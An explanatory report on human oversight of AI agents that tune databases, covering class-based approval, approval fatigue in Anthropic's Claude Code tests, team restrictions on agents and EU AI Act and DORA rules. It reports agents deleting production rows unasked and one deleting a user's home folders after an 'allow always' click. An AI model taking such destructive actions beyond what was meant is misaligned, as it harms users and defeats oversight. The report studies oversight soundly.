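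People therefore have to approve classes of change, each defined by a kind of change and conditions that the platform can check. For example, the company might let the tuners move any cache by up to 1 GB at a time, as long as at least 2 GB of memory would have stayed free on the busiest recorded day. An administrator could spend an afternoon deciding whether to approve that rule.

A person would still review changes outside the approved classes. If one change in 1,000 falls outside them, there would be 48 to review each day, which would take eight hours at ten minutes each. If one in 100 does, the company would need ten reviewers.

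Wider classes reduce this work but make mistakes more harmful, because a wrong decision about a class could harm all 100 databases within three minutes, while a wrong decision about a single change harms only one. The company can limit the harm by trying a new class on a few databases first, giving each approval an expiry date, and suspending the class automatically if performance falls too far. The platform also has to enforce the conditions, so "routine maintenance" is not a usable class, because the agent would decide what counts as routine.

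A person can check whether a class of changes works as intended by reviewing a random sample. As with test runs, a sample of 300 is enough to reveal most faults that affect 1% of changes, and reviewing it takes ten hours. But sampling is almost useless for catching a single disastrous change. If one of 48,000 changes is a bad deletion, the chance that the sample includes it is about 0.6%.

### How carefully people review

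The best published measurements of approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, an automatic check that blocks risky commands, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

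The company was arguing for its own product, which uses this classifier in place of most permission requests. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an administrator would be with a live database. However, they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what.

Adding a person after the classifier would hardly have helped. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused only six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all dangerous commands instead of 89.0%. If reviewers of the company's 48,000 daily changes did as badly as the tired testers, and one change in 1,000 was harmful, they would stop only two or three of the 48 harmful changes each day.

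Anthropic reports a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. With the classifier, the figure was 2.4%. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because the sessions were not randomly assigned, and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

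People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users may have preferred another approach, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily a prevented accident. Still, the gap suggests that a company gets more from its reviewers by asking them about a few plans or classes than about thousands of commands.

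Many users already approve whole classes of actions, but without setting conditions. By June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without individual approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Hapuarachchi cites a user of another coding agent who clicked "allow always" for a stuck software installation, after which the agent deleted their home folders.

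### How teams restrict their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot, and interviews with 20 teams. Of the agents in use or in a pilot, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

A limit on steps, like any budget of commands, doesn't stop a single bad one. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also used other restrictions:

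- One team's agent investigates incidents and writes bug reports but cannot change production. On another team, engineers carry out the agent's recommendations themselves.
- Some agents can write only in an isolated environment, and their work has to pass automatic checks before it reaches production.
- One agent has the same access rights as the person using it.
- Two teams have a language model score its confidence in each answer. Experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

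Reviewing by confidence score saves time if the score picks out the cases that need review, and the random sample helps show whether it does. A database operator could use the same method for index proposals and send a person the ones whose row estimates have been least reliable.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the order of the work in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to a sandbox.

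Pan and colleagues collected these data between April and November 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, so teams may now allow them more steps. The sample also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for agent developers. The figures are better evidence of what careful teams do than of how common each restriction is.

### What a person adds

Waiting for approval can make an outage longer. Suppose a bad setting stops the shop's database at 2 a.m., when it takes 5 orders a minute, and the engineer on call needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and approve the repair. The shop loses 100 orders that an automatic revert would have saved. At the daytime rate of 30 orders a minute, it would lose 600. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, so a short wait matters less for many of them. It matters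 more for an overloaded database, because retries can make the overload worse during the wait.

If people also approve requests mostly out of habit, waiting for approval delays the shop's repairs and adds little protection. This is a strong case against asking people to approve urgent, reversible repairs.

The case against asking people what the parts of a platform are for is much weaker. The finance department knows that the tax report runs every quarter, and an accountant may know that the old storage volume holds the archive. A month of measurements contains neither fact, so a better model with the same measurements would not find them.

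Anthropic's experiment did not test this kind of knowledge, because its dangerous commands were clearly dangerous and a program could recognise most of them from their text and context. A command to delete a volume that nobody has used for a month looks routine, but whether it is dangerous depends on what someone stored there years ago. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

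Human approval is useful when the reviewer knows something that the automatic checks don't cover. An administrator who approves a 5 GB cache adds little, because their charts show the same data that the tuner uses. The administrator may also be the wrong person to ask about the volume, since only the accountant knows what is on it.

### Who decides on the four proposals

The shop can sort its tuner's proposals by reversibility, reach (how much of the business a change could harm before someone undoes it) and uncertainty (how little the shop knows about the result).

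| Proposal | Reversibility | Reach | Uncertainty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the cache to 12 GB | Setting yes, lost orders no | The whole shop | High: one month of data | The tuner may go up to 8 GB; an administrator decides on anything larger |
| Add the customer and date index | Yes | Queries on orders, and a little work for each new order | Moderate | The tuner, within an approved class; a person reviews the results monthly |
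| Drop the tax-region index | Yes, after a slow rebuild | One report, and perhaps customers while it runs | High: no report ran that month | The tuner may hide the index; finance approves dropping it |
| Delete the storage volume | No, without a backup | Possibly the whole archive | High: contents unknown | A person who knows the contents, every time |

The shop should put a change in a class that the tuner handles without approval only if the change is acceptable in all three columns. It should not average the columns, for the same reason that safety should not be part of an average score.

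Someone can remove some of the uncertainty in a few minutes by opening the volume and listing its files. If they are leftovers from a forgotten test, deleting them is still irreversible, but that no longer matters. Checking is often more useful than just approving or refusing the deletion, because the shop also learns how to treat similar volumes.

The index class also needs conditions. Besides monitoring queries and saving their old plans, the shop might allow index builds only at night and limit the disk space they use.

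### What a reviewer needs to see

A request such as "Remove unused index to improve performance. Approve?" invites a reflexive yes. It states the agent's conclusion and leaves out everything a person would need to question it. A useful request to drop the tax-region index would contain four things:

1. **The exact change.** The command itself, the database it will run on, and when. "Unused index" is an interpretation, whereas the name of the index may remind someone in finance what it is for.
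2. **The predicted effect and its uncertainty.** For example, each new order takes 2% less time to record, with a likely range of 0–4%, and the shop saves 300 MB of storage.
3. **What nobody tested.** The measurements cover 30 days. They include no quarterly or yearly job.
4. **The way back.** Rebuilding takes 40 minutes and slows new orders meanwhile. Hiding the index first would allow an immediate return.

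The third item is the most likely to change the decision because it gives finance a question it can answer, about the calendar, instead of one about database statistics.

The cache proposal leaves out a number that can change a reviewer's decision. On the shop's busiest days, everything apart from the cache needs 5 GB of memory. A reviewer who sees that figure next to the proposed 12 GB can add them up, see that the total of 17 GB exceeds the machine's 16 GB, and refuse the change.

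An approval should cover only the change the reviewer saw. If the tuner submits a change at 2 a.m. and the administrator approves it at 9 a.m., the platform should repeat its automatic checks before applying it, in case another controller has changed something in between.

Approving a change should not remove the later checks on it. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* reports that pressing "Apply" in Azure's web portal keeps the automatic validation that a hand-run command skips. Someone who runs the command by hand to be careful may therefore end up with less protection.

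### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud and data-centre services. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health, safety and property.

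An ordinary database tuner does not fit that description. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that optimises a network or predicts its load. By the same reasoning, a controller that only moves computing jobs to save money would probably not be high-risk, but one that could also switch off the fire protection would be. These examples accompany the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out in May, before the amendment, so borderline cases remain uncertain.

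Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. These requirements are closest to supervision. The Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally do so.

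Article 14 also covers approval by habit. It requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness may not be enough, given that the testers' attention faded over a session.

The duties for Annex III systems, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect a further delay. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

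### Change management in financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, matters more for database tuning, but only in finance. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other regulated financial firms. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their computer systems in a controlled way, whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent makes it.

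A supplementary regulation, (EU) 2024/1774, requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out, so a bank could not let its tuning agent approve its own proposals. The bank also needs a procedure for abandoning or reversing a failed change. In an emergency it can act first, but it must document, assess and approve the change afterwards. Some smaller firms have lighter duties.

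DORA does not specify whether one approval can cover a class of 48,000 daily changes. It bases change management on risk assessment, so approving a narrow, well-tested range in advance seems compatible. A bank would still need to record each change, and should agree on the arrangement with its supervisor before relying on it.

| Platform | AI Act's oversight duty | DORA's change-management duty |
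|---|---|---|
| Online shop's orders database with a tuner | No | No |
| Bank's payments database with a tuner | Normally no | Yes |
| Cloud provider's automatic index service | Normally no | Not directly; a bank that uses it remains responsible |
| AI fire-alarm control in a cloud data centre | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Only if a financial firm runs the data centre |

Most data platforms outside finance, including those of shops, manufacturers and software companies, are therefore subject to neither duty. Neither law would require the shop to get anyone's approval before its tuner deleted the old storage volume, although tax and data-protection rules may require the shop to keep the orders on it.
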